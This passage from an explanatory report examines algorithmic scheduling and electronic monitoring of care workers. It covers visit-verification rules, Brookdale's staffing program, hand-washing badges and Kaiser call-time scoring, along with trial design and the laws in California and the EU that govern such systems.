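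Other states are limiting manual entries or extending EVV to more carers. Illinois set a 75 per cent compliance threshold for home health agencies from April, according to Meridian's *Illinois Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) system transition* (2026). Virginia stopped accepting web entries in October, so carers must use an app or a landline, though they may still provide care in the community. In its notice, *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)*, Virginia DMAS promises no penalties before January 2027. Ohio has proposed making GPS compulsory for every provider and ending the exemption for live-in carers.

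Colorado proposed ending exemptions for live-in carers too. In *Medicaid's always got a bullseye on its back* (Wood, 2026), carers say families could have to choose between pay and urgent care. A mother who hears her disabled son choking at three in the morning will help him before she clocks in. ADvancing States and two associations of state directors (2026) also say oversight should reflect how care works, including when someone gives support around the clock.

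Refusing unmatched bills can affect many honest carers for each false visit it stops. Suppose an agency bills for 1,000 visits, of which ten never happened. If eight of those ten have no record, the rule stops eight false payments. But if dead phones and forgotten clock-ins leave 5 per cent of the real visits without a record, the rule also blocks payment for about 50 real visits. Carers need manual entry so that those visits are paid, but inspectors distrust it because it can also let through some of the eight false ones.

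States could use the new rules to test whether stricter checks work. A state could introduce a rule in randomly chosen counties first, then contact a random sample of clients the day after a billed visit to ask whether the carer came and for how long. Inspectors could make unannounced visits to clients who can't answer reliably or might be covering for a carer. Billing data alone would be misleading, because refusing bills that don't match a visit record will reduce payments whether those bills are fraudulent or honest. The state should also measure missed visits, late wages, running costs and how often clients go out. It could use GPS in some counties and only a telephone check-in in others to find out whether recording the location as well as the time makes any difference.

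### Verifying a visit with less tracking

Some opponents of GPS want Congress to ban it. A 2021 bill known as Cures 2.0 would have prohibited GPS and biometrics in personal care, according to The Mighty (2022), a health website. States can already avoid GPS without a new law by accepting a call from the client's landline or a check-in on a device fixed in the home, neither of which tracks anyone outside the home. A client without a landline would need the fixed device.

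A phone app could also reveal less by checking its position against the client's address on the phone itself and sending the state only "at home" or "in the community". Payers seldom need more than that. Colorado pays more for care in Denver, and the inspectors found eight bills that charged the Denver rate for care elsewhere, but recording only the county would have been enough to catch them.

Other changes would make clocking in and out less disruptive. New Mexico issues tablets that store visits for up to seven days, so a carer in a remote area doesn't have to look for a signal. Pennsylvania, Missouri and Virginia let leftover minutes accumulate across visits, which reduces the pressure to leave exactly on a quarter-hour. People in the San Francisco study asked for carers to stay logged in on outings and for a longer grace period at each end of a shift, which would have let the clients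 who needed the toilet go first.

Inspections could replace some of the tracking. The National Alliance for Care at Home (2026), which represents providers, calls on-site surveys and audits one of the most effective ways to find fraud, and wants more money for the overstretched state agencies that do them. Its members have an interest in less daily paperwork, but an inspector can check whether an agency exists, employs the people it names and visits the clients it bills for.

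If a client directs her own care, it may be enough for her to confirm the visits at the end of each week, with occasional checks for pressure or collusion. A client with dementia needs somebody to notice quickly when her carer doesn't come. The agency can do that without GPS by ringing her if the carer hasn't called in from her landline soon after the visit was due.

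## Are patients safer or better looked after?

A visit record can show that a carer arrived, but not whether the visit helped the client. Employers and unions both say they speak for patients, but few studies of management software have tracked patients' outcomes. Wells and Park found limited evidence of how hospitals' AI tools work in practice or who bears the risks. The most useful evidence comes from research on two older questions: whether patients do better with more nurses, and what happens when employers monitor care staff electronically.

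### Nurse numbers, deaths and missed care

*Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, an overview of research on safe staffing, describes a review by Kane and colleagues of 101 nurse staffing studies published up to 2006. Kane's team pooled data from 28 of them and concluded that patients had lower odds of dying in hospitals with more registered nurses. A 2014 review of 35 studies for NICE, which issues guidance to England's health service, found strong evidence that lower nurse staffing was associated with more deaths and falls.

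Almost all of those 35 studies compared staffing and outcomes at a single point in time, and most compared whole hospitals. A hospital that can afford more nurses may also have better equipment and more doctors, so some of the difference in deaths probably has other causes.

The links are also smaller than campaigners on either side tend to imply. *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals*, a 2023 review, found a statistically significant link between more registered nurses and fewer deaths in seven of 12 studies. In one study, the odds of death were less than 1 per cent lower for each extra hour of registered nurse time per patient per day. If four in 100 patients would otherwise die, that is about one fewer death per 3,000 patients.

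In intensive care, by contrast, Neuraz and colleagues found that the risk of death was 3.5 times as high when each nurse had more than 2.5 patients as when each had fewer than one. In their study, which the same review covers, they followed patients and staffing over time, so lasting differences between hospitals are a less likely explanation. But a unit can also be stretched because several patients got worse at once, and those patients were already more likely to die.

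Short staffing can harm patients without killing them. *Are hospital nurse staffing practices associated with postoperative cardiac events and death?*, another systematic review, cites research showing that nurses who are short of time ration care, putting urgent treatment first and leaving out tasks such as teaching patients, planning their discharge and coordinating their later care. The effects may appear only after the patient has gone home.

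Nurses who protested in San Francisco in April 2024 said that hospital staffing software leaves out some of the same work. They said it does not count preparing chemotherapy or explaining care to families, and so often provides too few staff for the next shift (VCPost, *San Francisco Nurses March to Oppose Hospitals' Use of Unproven AI*, 2024). If they are right, the software allows no time for some of the tasks that nurses drop first when they are busy, and a hospital that counts only deaths on the ward will not notice the gap.

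Staff hours are also an incomplete measure of care because they don't reflect how well a nurse knows the ward or the patient. An hour worked by a gig nurse on her first day on a ward counts the same as an hour worked by a colleague who has been there for years, and the total doesn't change when a new home nurse takes over a familiar one's hours.

### From patients' needs to staff hours

Programs that staff by need begin with an assessment of each patient. The program looks up a standard time for each task the patient needs, adds up the minutes for everybody on the unit, and divides the total by the minutes one worker has:

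staff needed = total minutes of care ÷ minutes per worker

In a home where 36 residents each need 50 minutes of help during the day shift, the total is 1,800 minutes. A caregiver on an eight-hour shift has 450 minutes after a half-hour break, so the program recommends four caregivers. If the tasks take 20 per cent longer than the standard times, the residents need 2,160 minutes, or 4.8 caregivers. Four caregivers would leave six hours of care undone, or ten minutes per resident.

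Errors in both directions matter less, because one resident's quick breakfast makes up for another's slow one, but a bias in one direction adds up across all residents on every shift.

Even if a home estimates average care needs accurately, employing exactly enough people for an average day will leave it short-staffed on about half of all days. Suppose each resident's care time varies by about 20 minutes either way, independently of the others'. The total would then be at least two hours above average on about one shift in six. To be safe on most days, a home needs some spare staff time, which will look like overstaffing on days when it isn't needed.

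### Brookdale's stopwatch times

Brookdale Senior Living, the largest American operator of homes for older people, used a program of this kind called Service Alignment. The Washington Post's *Assisted living managers say an algorithm prevented hiring enough staff* (2024) traces it to a company that Brookdale later absorbed. About 20 years earlier, that company's executives had used stopwatches to time caregivers making beds and changing soiled briefs. Brookdale extended the program to all its homes between 2013 and 2016.

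The Post interviewed more than 35 current and former employees and read internal documents. Ten former managers said the program failed to allow for residents with dementia, whose showers can take two or three times as long because they may refuse to undress in front of someone they don't remember. At one home near Fort Worth, the program allowed 20 minutes for a shower, or 200 minutes for ten. If four of those ten residents had dementia and took 50 minutes each, the staff would need 320 minutes and fall two hours behind.

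The total minutes of care also can't show whether a caregiver is close enough to help. In New Port Richey, Florida, the program recommended fewer caregivers than the home had buildings. A rule requiring at least one caregiver in each building would have prevented that, whatever the task times. In Chicago, the lifts were so small that taking residents to dinner required more trips than the program allowed for. Brookdale sent someone to study the trips and then restored the earlier staffing level, so managers could sometimes get a wrong assumption corrected.

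Management decisions also biased staffing downward. Many homes had to cut staff when the program arrived. Where it recommended more staff, a senior director told regional managers that no home would get more than two extra full-time employees. If the program correctly recommends cutting four people at one home and adding four at another, this cap leaves the company two people short. The director told the Post that she meant her message to help managers judge the program's guidance against residents' actual needs.

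Former employees said that managers who scheduled more people than the program advised had to propose a plan of correction, and that those who repeatedly overscheduled risked losing part of their bonus. Brookdale called these descriptions inaccurate. It said that local managers set their own staffing levels and that the program allowed for each building's layout and residents' changing needs.

Families also paid according to residents' assessed needs. At one home, people with special cognitive or psychological needs paid an extra $468 to $703 a month for an average of about 14 minutes of additional care a day, by the Post's calculation. That is roughly $66 to $99 an hour. The charge would have had to cover more than a caregiver's wage, but families paying it could reasonably expect the full 14 minutes.

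The best figures on actual staffing come from a lawsuit in which an expert for residents analysed time sheets from seven Brookdale homes in North Carolina for 2016 to 2022. All seven fell below the state's minimum for care staff on at least 10 per cent of shifts, and four did so on at least a third. Brookdale's expert replied that the analysis left out people, such as cooks, who clocked in under another department but helped with care. That could account for some of the shortfall, but it also suggests that the time sheets don't show how much care residents received.

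There is serious evidence that residents came to harm, but it doesn't separate the program's effect from other causes. In Jacksonville, Florida, an 89-year-old woman with dementia died after falling in her room, where staff had left her alone for two hours and 40 minutes. State investigators cited the home for neglect. Brookdale had recently fired the home's manager, who had added workers without approval after repeatedly asking for more help. The company denies wrongdoing, and the family's medical expert could not say that a quicker response would have saved her. No study has compared residents' falls or deaths in homes with and without the program.

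Two later court settlements did not decide whether the program had left homes short of staff. A shareholder had sued Brookdale's directors over the program, and in July 2025 a judge approved a settlement that required governance reforms and $1.9 million for her legal costs. *Brookdale to implement reforms, pay $1.9 million in attorney's fees* (Bonvissuto, 2025) reports that the company denied the claims and that court documents did not specify the reforms. In October 2025 another judge approved a settlement with Californian residents, which deals mostly with access for disabled people. RBGG, a law firm that represented the residents, says Brookdale must also describe its staffing more clearly at two homes and report staffing figures for those homes to the residents' lawyers for two years.

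### Badges that track hand-washing

Monitoring is easier to defend when it counts something that directly protects patients, such as hand-washing. Staff who skip it can carry infections between patients, and in many hospitals staff skip it more than half the time.

Staats, Dai and colleagues studied 71 hospital units whose staff wore radio badges in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2017). The badges recorded when caregivers entered a patient's room and whether they used the soap or sanitiser dispenser, and managers could see each person's results. The data covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals and over 20 million occasions for hand-washing, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*.

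*Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (RFID Journal, 2016) reports that compliance rose from about 40 per cent to about 55 per cent. The units started monitoring at different times over three years. In an earlier conference summary, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015) explained that this let them separate the effect of the badges from general trends, such as a public campaign. This makes the evidence much stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison.

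Hand-washing compliance rose in 55 of the 71 units, with larger gains in units where staff already washed their hands more often. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that dispenser use rose for 20 months and then declined. After three years it was back to its first-month level, which was still well above where it had started.

Some units stopped using the badges, typically after a year, when the budget ran out. Compliance in these units had been about 46 per cent before monitoring began and fell to about 44 per cent after it ended, so staff had not formed a lasting habit. Dai suggests that monitoring had replaced caregivers' own motivation with a fear of penalties, and that neither was left once the badges were gone, but she says the data can't show what people were thinking. Staff may instead have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that managers no longer cared. The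 loss of the earlier gain matters more than the fall below the starting level, which was only two points and came from a small number of units, either nine or 12 depending on the account.

A dispenser count doesn't show how well someone washed, or whether fewer patients got infections. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reviewed such technology in *Effects of the Implementation of Intelligent Technology for Hand Hygiene in Hospitals* because the existing evidence was insufficient and conflicting. Genovesi (2026) reported in *Sustained Health Care–Associated Infection Reduction Among Electronic Hand Hygiene Monitoring System Clients* that infections at 25 hospitals were 47 per cent lower in 2024 than before monitoring began. Genovesi works for the company that sells the system, and the analysis compares the hospitals only with their own past. Hospitals may buy such a system after an unusually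 bad year, and infections would then probably have fallen anyway.

Monitoring hand-washing is still worthwhile for patients, partly because the extra washing takes little time from other work. A nurse may have up to 100 occasions to wash her hands in a 12-hour shift. Raising compliance by 15 percentage points would then mean up to 15 more washes, which would take less than eight minutes at 30 seconds each.

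Rosters also affect hand-washing. In a related study of more than 4,000 caregivers, compliance fell from 43 per cent at the start of a 12-hour shift to 35 per cent at the end. That fall is about half the gain from the badges, so a hospital that buys monitoring while lengthening shifts could lose much of the benefit.

### Fifteen minutes on the advice line

Nurses on the telephone advice lines of Kaiser Permanente, which provides care to more than nine million people in California, describe a much less helpful kind of monitoring. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former nurses said managers routinely criticised them or called them into meetings if they spent more than 15 minutes on a call. They said call time also counted towards a monthly performance score.

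One nurse took a call from an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer. The nurse wanted to comfort her but stopped because she feared a lower score. Another, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, stayed on the line with a suicidal man for more than an hour until the police arrived, although she knew managers could question her about it. As a union steward, she had been to meetings where managers' only criticism of a nurse's call was its length.

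Kaiser told The Markup that it doesn't judge staff by their average call time or enforce targets for call length, and that people review the results of any tools it uses. The two accounts conflict directly. In early 2018, National Nurses United, whose affiliate represents the nurses, described in its magazine a written record of a verbal warning given to a Kaiser nurse for long average call times. This suggests that managers once used the measure, but more recent evidence, such as the nurses' latest score sheets, could show whether they still do.

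Sanchez feared that her long call would distort her average for weeks. If she took 400 calls a month averaging 14 minutes, one 70-minute call would add only about eight seconds to the average. Nurses whose callers regularly need more time would be at a much greater disadvantage. The nurses say calls with an interpreter often take 30 minutes or more. A nurse with interpreters on a fifth of her calls would average 15.6 minutes even if her other calls took 12 minutes each.

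The nurses also described scores that didn't reflect the care they gave. Pa Vue recalled losing marks for repeating advice to a patient with unusual symptoms and possible heart trouble. In 2024 Kaiser tested an AI tool that rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice. One nurse said it "would grade us wrong all the time". The test ended that November.

Nobody has shown that these calls harmed patients. CalMatters, the news organisation that includes The Markup, asked the state regulator for records in 2024 and found no patient complaints about Kaiser's call times. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety, because a caller who gets two pieces of advice instead of four is unlikely to know what she missed. The nurses can't tell whether the patient came to harm, because their contact with her ends with the call.

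Kaiser could fairly argue that long calls make other patients wait. A nurse who averages 15 minutes a call can take four calls an hour, compared with 3.3 if she averages 18, and a caller still waiting may have chest pain. Speed is worth measuring on an advice line, but a target needs to allow longer calls for patients like the suicidal man.

### Why counted work crowds out the rest

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. In their multitask model, a worker has several tasks, and her employer can measure some of them better than others. A simple version has two tasks. Let x be a nurse's effort on the task her employer counts, such as finishing calls quickly, and y her effort on the task it doesn't, such as comforting the caller. Her payoff is:

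bx + my − ½(x² + y²) − kxy

Here b is how strongly she feels pushed towards the counted task, whether by her employer or her own conscience, and m is the same for the uncounted one. The last two terms are the cost of her effort. The number k runs from 0 to just under 1 and measures how much the tasks compete for her time and energy. As long as she does some of both, her best choice is:

x = (b − km) ÷ (1 − k²)

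y = (m − kb) ÷ (1 − k²)

If k is 0.5 and b and m are both 6, she puts 4 units of effort into each task. If her employer starts scoring the counted task and b rises to 9, her effort on that task, x, doubles to 8, which makes her score look excellent. Her effort on the other task, y, halves to 2, although she cares about the caller as much as she did before.

More pressure on a counted task helps the patient only when the extra effort is worth more to him than the uncounted work it displaces. Hand-washing easily meets that condition, because it matters a lot to patients and takes only seconds from other work. On the advice line, every minute a nurse saves is a minute she doesn't spend with that caller, and a frightened caller may value the uncounted care far more than a quick answer.

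The model can also represent Dai's explanation of what happened when hospitals removed the badges. Suppose a nurse's own motivation to wash her hands gives her a b of 6. Monitoring adds 5 but reduces her own motivation to 4, so b is 9 while she wears the badge. When the hospital removes the badge, b drops to 4, which is lower than the original 6.

Kaiser's mental health service shows how the problem can affect a whole organisation. California measured how soon patients got a first appointment. Therapists told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that Kaiser improved its figures by counting brief telephone interviews as first appointments, while patients waited too long for follow-up care. Years later, Kaiser told LAist that it was meeting the time limit for 95 per cent of initial non-urgent appointments. That may be a real improvement, but the figure does not cover follow-up appointments.

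Care companies can still be tempted to misreport their figures when they are measured on staffing instead of speed. California accused Brookdale of overstating the hours its nurses spent on residents to get better ratings, and the company paid $3.25 million to settle the case, according to Courthouse News' *Brookdale Senior Living Center settles California case over inflated ratings*.

### What a trial should count

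A trial of scheduling or monitoring software should therefore record both the care that the software doesn't count and what happens to patients afterwards.

| Where | Patient outcomes to record |
|---|---|
| Hospital ward | Falls with injury, infections, pressure sores, missed care, return to hospital within 30 days, deaths |
| Home care | Missed and late visits, falls, emergency admissions, tasks left undone, clients' own rating of their care |
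| Assisted living | Falls with injury, missed showers and meals, time alone beyond the agreed limit, emergency admissions |
| Advice line | Emergency visits and admissions within a week, repeat calls about the same problem, quality of advice in a sample of recordings |

Deaths are worth recording as a check for serious harm, but they make a poor main outcome. If 4 per cent of patients normally die, a trial would need more than six million patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the small effect of one extra nursing hour. Missed care is common enough to study in a much smaller trial. If 30 per cent of patients went without something they needed, about 1,250 patients in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 25 per cent. A real trial would need more patients, because those on one ward share the same nurses.

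People whose own scores don't depend on the results should collect the data on patients' safety and care. A manager who loses her bonus over falls may record fewer of them, and a well-staffed ward may record more minor falls because somebody is there to see them. Broken hips and hospital admissions are harder to hide or overlook. Researchers could also interview a random sample of patients about missed care, and ask relatives when a patient can't answer.

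The trial should also record how many staff actually worked, so that researchers can separate the effect of the software from that of having more or fewer nurses. Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues (2022) used a suitable method in *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service*, linking rosters to patient records at three hospitals and measuring the share of target nursing hours that each ward filled each day.

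Combined results could hide harm to the people who need the most time. A faster advice line might help most callers but fail those who need an interpreter, and a tighter roster might suit every resident except those with dementia, so the trial should report results for these groups separately. It should also run long enough to show whether any gains last. The hand-washing gains were still growing after a year and a half, and a trial that stopped then would have missed the later decline.

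## Do consultation, human review and legal rights change what the system does?

A trial can show that a staffing program leaves residents unwashed or drives nurses to quit, but somebody still has to make the employer change the program. Some reformers trust consultation, in which the employer explains the system, listens to staff and then decides. Others think staff need the power to refuse, or limits that a regulator or court will enforce. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence, and that collective bargaining should cover its introduction and design.

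### An experiment in three German factories

The most direct test of consultation is an OECD laboratory experiment, *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*. Workers in three German manufacturing firms took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works council, which employees elect to represent them inside the firm, consulted each other about the design. They agreed on one that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve job quality.

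Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment as showing that consultation preserved productivity while improving job quality. This slightly overstates the result, which rests on participants' judgments about what the design would do. Nobody has yet tested the design in a working factory. The OECD paper recommends tests with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

The result is still believable, because some improvements cost an employer very little. Suppose new software raises output by 10 per cent. The workers want to see their own scores, which would cost the firm nothing, and to have a short pause between tasks, which would reduce the gain by one percentage point. They also want a lower target, which would reduce it by 12. They could well get the scores and the pause by talking to the employer, since the firm would keep nine points of its gain and may not have known that the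 pause mattered. They are unlikely to get the lower target this way, because it would leave the firm worse off than before it bought the software. Whether they get it depends on what they can do if the employer refuses.

German works councils have a legal right to share decisions about technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if the council and employer can't agree. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense. The managers in the experiment therefore came from firms where staff representatives can hold up a new system. In terms of the Nash product, this right raises the workers' fallback. An American home care agency can usually install software without its carers' agreement, so the same conversation there might achieve much less.

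The factories also had no patients. A pause between tasks on an assembly line doesn't make anyone's breakfast late.

### Whom firms ask

In the OECD's survey of managers, 63 per cent of firms said they consulted workers about these tools. But they mainly consulted managers, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, by TUAC, the trade union body that advises the OECD. TUAC has an interest in showing that consultation is weak, but the managers who answered the survey had little reason to understate how widely their firms consulted.

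A ward manager can tell a software supplier that rosters take her 15 hours a month, but she may not know that her nurses are afraid to turn down a shift, or that the newest one never asks for a weekend off.

The OECD advises firms to consult workers when they introduce algorithmic management. TUAC wants full bargaining rights and points to Nordic evidence that the harm is smaller where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. Firms that share decisions with their staff probably treat them better in other ways, so influence over the software may explain only part of the difference.

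In November 2026, the Australian parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published a final report with more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law. According to Dynamic Business' summary, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee heard that staff often experience AI as something management imposes on them, and it asked the government to encourage earlier and more genuine consultation before AI tools go live.

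Encouragement may add little to what Australian employers already have to do. The industry awards that set minimum conditions require employers to consult workers before changing their regular rosters, but the standard clause excludes people with irregular or unpredictable hours. A home carer whose app changes her visits every day may therefore have no right to be consulted.

Staff could also contribute more if they had a specific schedule to examine. The union representative at the Trondheim nursing home supported the AI project until he read a roster. Before introducing a new scheduling program, an agency could use it to reschedule last month's visits and show carers the result. They would quickly spot a missing meal break or a 40-kilometre drive.

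### Knowing enough to object

A carer can't object to a program's decision if she doesn't know a program made it. Solano-Kamaiko, Tan and Ming interviewed 22 home care workers, agency staff and worker advocates about AI. The home care workers did not understand how AI works, how it could use their data or why it might keep that data. They were also unaware that agencies were already using AI in their work, mainly to match carers with shifts.

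Part of this may be a matter of vocabulary, because a carer can know that an app picks her visits without calling it AI. A study of 22 people in several roles also can't show how common the problem is. But a carer who doesn't know that a program set her route will probably blame her coordinator, who may be unable to change the setting that caused the trouble.

The interviewees feared that carers would take the blame for AI's mistakes and have to prove the program wrong. If a program cut a carer's hours from 25 a week to 18, for example, she could show that it had made a mistake only if she knew which visits were available, who got them and why. The agency holds all of that information, while her own phone shows only where she went. The interviewees wanted new regulation and democratic control over how agencies use AI.

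Software can supply some of the missing reasons, as the Toronto scheduling tool did with its codes for refused shifts. But nobody can tell from a single code whether the program refuses one group of nurses more often than another. Somebody has to compare many cases, which is one reason the advocates who worked with Ming and colleagues wanted data from hundreds of carers. Since 2021, Spanish law has helped by requiring ordinary firms as well as platforms to tell works councils about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions.

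### What a human reviewer can do

Employers often answer complaints about software by saying that a person makes the final decision. This protects workers only if that person has information the program lacks and can disagree with its output without suffering for it.

Amazon's account of its system shows how little human review can mean. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) quotes a 2018 letter about a worker Amazon had fired in Baltimore, in which a lawyer for the company wrote that its system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations regarding quality or productivity without input from supervisors". After The Verge published the letter in 2019, Amazon denied that an automatic system fires anyone and said supervisors could override the process. Both statements could be true, because software can issue a warning that a supervisor has the power to stop, but neither shows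 how often supervisors do so.

The manager who excused part of a Washington State worker's idle time changed the result. But the scanner's record shows only that the worker stopped scanning. A reviewer who relies on that record can't tell a toilet break from a broken machine. Suppose software issues 100 warnings in a month and 20 of them result from breakdowns. A reviewer who rereads only the scanning data will see a gap in all 100 cases and confirm every warning, while one who also checks the repair log can find the 20 caused by breakdowns.

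Some reviewers believe a result is wrong but feel unable to change it. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) studied a tool a county used to score homeless people who needed housing. Workers described scores they believed were wrong and potentially harmful, but often felt powerless, especially because the tool's workings were deliberately kept secret. One said the only remedy was to run an alternative version of the assessment, which staff were "really not supposed to" do.

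Brookdale's managers may have had a more personal reason to agree with the program. Former employees say repeated overscheduling could cost managers part of their bonus, though the company disputes this. If the former employees are right, managers risked losing money for scheduling more staff than the program recommended but not for scheduling fewer, so their reviews would have tended to keep staffing low.

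Careful human review is practical for rare, serious decisions such as firing someone, but not for every roster change. A warehouse manager with ten warnings a week to review could spend half an hour on each and finish in five hours. A home care agency whose program rearranges 600 visits a day would need ten hours a day to review each change for one minute. Rosters therefore need limits built into the program, such as a meal break it can't remove or a cap on late changes, and someone in the office who can fix the problems carers raise.

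European courts have started to examine what human reviewers actually do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's removal of drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a nursing app's reliability score might count as an automated decision if it largely determines who gets work.

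### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California's legislature has twice passed bills to require human review. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, in October 2025. The trade news site HR Dive reported that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to harmless tools, and suggested that coming rules from the state's privacy agency would address some of the other problems. On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower bill, SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027.

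SB 947 lost several protections over the summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the June version, and GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text that Newsom signed.

| | June 2026 | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Workers it covers | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Reviewer's task | Investigate the decision independently | Corroborate the software's output, possibly from the same data |
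| What a worker can ask for | A copy of up to 12 months of her data, with the software's output, its supplier and any impact assessment | A description of her own data |
| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned as a basis for employment decisions | Banned only where the employer acts against someone for using her legal rights |

*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the law as ensuring that real people review automated decisions. People will review them, but a reviewer could comply by only rereading the scanning data. The description of a worker's own data also does little to help her when the employer compares her with others. A picker who learns that she averaged 280 items an hour can't tell whether she was among the slowest 5 per cent without seeing her colleagues' figures.

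A nurse whose app classifies her as a contractor would first have to show that she is legally an employee. The review and notice rules cover only discipline and dismissal, so a carer whose hours fall from 25 to 18 gets neither review nor notice unless her employer cut her hours as a punishment.

The most useful part of the law may be its rule on the burden of proof. Once someone shows that software contributed to a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely mainly on the software or that it followed the rules. This partly addresses the home carers' fear of having to prove a program wrong.

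The civil penalty is only $500 per violation. If a proper review takes two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, an employer that skips it saves $120. On the penalty alone, skipping reviews saves money unless the chance of getting caught is above 24 per cent. Courts can also award legal fees and punitive damages, which makes skipping reviews much less attractive. A union can waive the whole law in a collective agreement, but only if the agreement itself protects workers from algorithmic management.

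Unions got seven of the nine AI bills they pushed for, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). The governor vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. One new law, AB 1883, restricts surveillance tools that infer emotions. Nicolle Pillion, who takes calls from Kaiser patients, told Johnson that she had struggled with software that scored her empathy, because her voice is hoarse. AB 1883 may not cover such software if rating how a nurse sounds is different from inferring her emotions.

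Another law requires clinics and hospitals to take reasonable steps to let licensed staff use their own judgement when software informs a patient's care, as GovBuddy's *AB 1979* explains. It should help a nurse who thinks a program has misjudged a patient, but probably not one who thinks a program has put too few nurses on the shift, because staffing is a management decision. A related bill addressed the problem that some staff don't know they may disagree. Its April version required a written notice telling care workers that they could override such software, according to California Assembly's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026).

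### Fines for warehouse tracking

Annette Bernhardt, a labour researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called the Californian laws a breakthrough but said much more remained to be done. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), she said employers using monitoring and algorithmic management faced "literally no rules of the road". California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, is an exception. It requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of any quota, and bars them from enforcing one that stops people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules.

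In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million, or $100 for each of 59,017 violations, for failing to provide the quota descriptions at two warehouses. Amazon appealed, again denying that it had fixed quotas. A company may be able to avoid such a law by comparing workers with their colleagues instead of with a fixed number, since the pace that counts as too slow then changes every week.

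The French data regulator's case against Amazon dealt more directly with the software's settings. In December 2023 the regulator fined the company's French warehouse business €32 million under the GDPR. It objected to three indicators, which recorded items scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the last, pauses of one to ten minutes, and pauses of ten minutes or more. It held that measuring interruptions so precisely could force workers to justify every break. Amazon disagreed and appealed, but said it would switch off the alert for fast scanning and raise the ten-minute threshold to 30 minutes.

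This is rare evidence of a legal decision changing a setting. Under the new threshold, a French picker could go to the toilet several times in a morning without triggering the idle-time alert, as long as each absence lasted less than half an hour. But the case doesn't show whether her target stayed the same. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can satisfy data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

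### New European rules and their gaps

The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses the weaknesses of human review most fully. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists its main rights as information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions, and a way to contest them. The directive also requires platforms to employ enough reviewers with the training and authority to overrule the software, and protects those reviewers from dismissal for doing their job. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. If Brookdale's managers had had similar protection, they could have added caregivers without worrying about a bonus.

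Few workers can use these rights yet. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Human Rights Watch's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by the day before the deadline, and that about half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation. Late countries risk fines. Until her country passes a law, a carer generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. The directive may not cover some of the marketplaces where Spanish families choose a carer from a list, because it applies to platforms that organise the work, not those that only advertise it.

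The AI Act applies to ordinary employers as well as platforms. Its rules for high-risk systems cover AI that evaluates workers, helps decide on promotion or dismissal, or allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or traits. Employers will have to tell workers before using such a system and put a competent person in charge of overseeing it. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

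Even then, much of the software may fall outside the Act. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) bases this argument on the OECD survey, in which most of the tools that managers reported were not AI. European Commission guidelines also exclude some mathematical optimisation from the Act's definition of AI. The Act could therefore give a nurse rights against a program that has learned to predict her absences, but none against a simple optimiser that gives her six shifts in a row.

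The planned Quality Jobs Act might close that gap. At the end of November 2026, the Commission's executive vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped that the Commission would adopt it in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. The European Parliament and member states would then have to agree on it. Aloisi and De Stefano want it to cover all workplace systems, whether or not they use AI, and to require employers to suspend harmful ones. They also want employers to stay responsible for software they buy.

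| Law | Whom it covers | What it gives workers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California quota law | Workers in large warehouses | Written quotas, and none that prevent breaks | In force; Amazon appealed against a $5.9 million fine |
| California SB 947 | Employees | Human corroboration of discipline and dismissal, with notice afterwards | Starts in July 2027 |
| GDPR | People whose data an organisation uses | Access to their data and limits on fully automated decisions | In force; Amazon appealed against a €32 million fine |
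| Platform Work Directive | People working through platforms | Information, human review and a right to contest decisions | Deadline passed on 2 December; most countries late |
| AI Act's employment duties | Workers managed with high-risk AI | Notice and human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Quality Jobs Act | Employees generally, if the Commission follows its plan | Rights still under discussion | Planned |

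### Does the law explain the gap between America and Europe?

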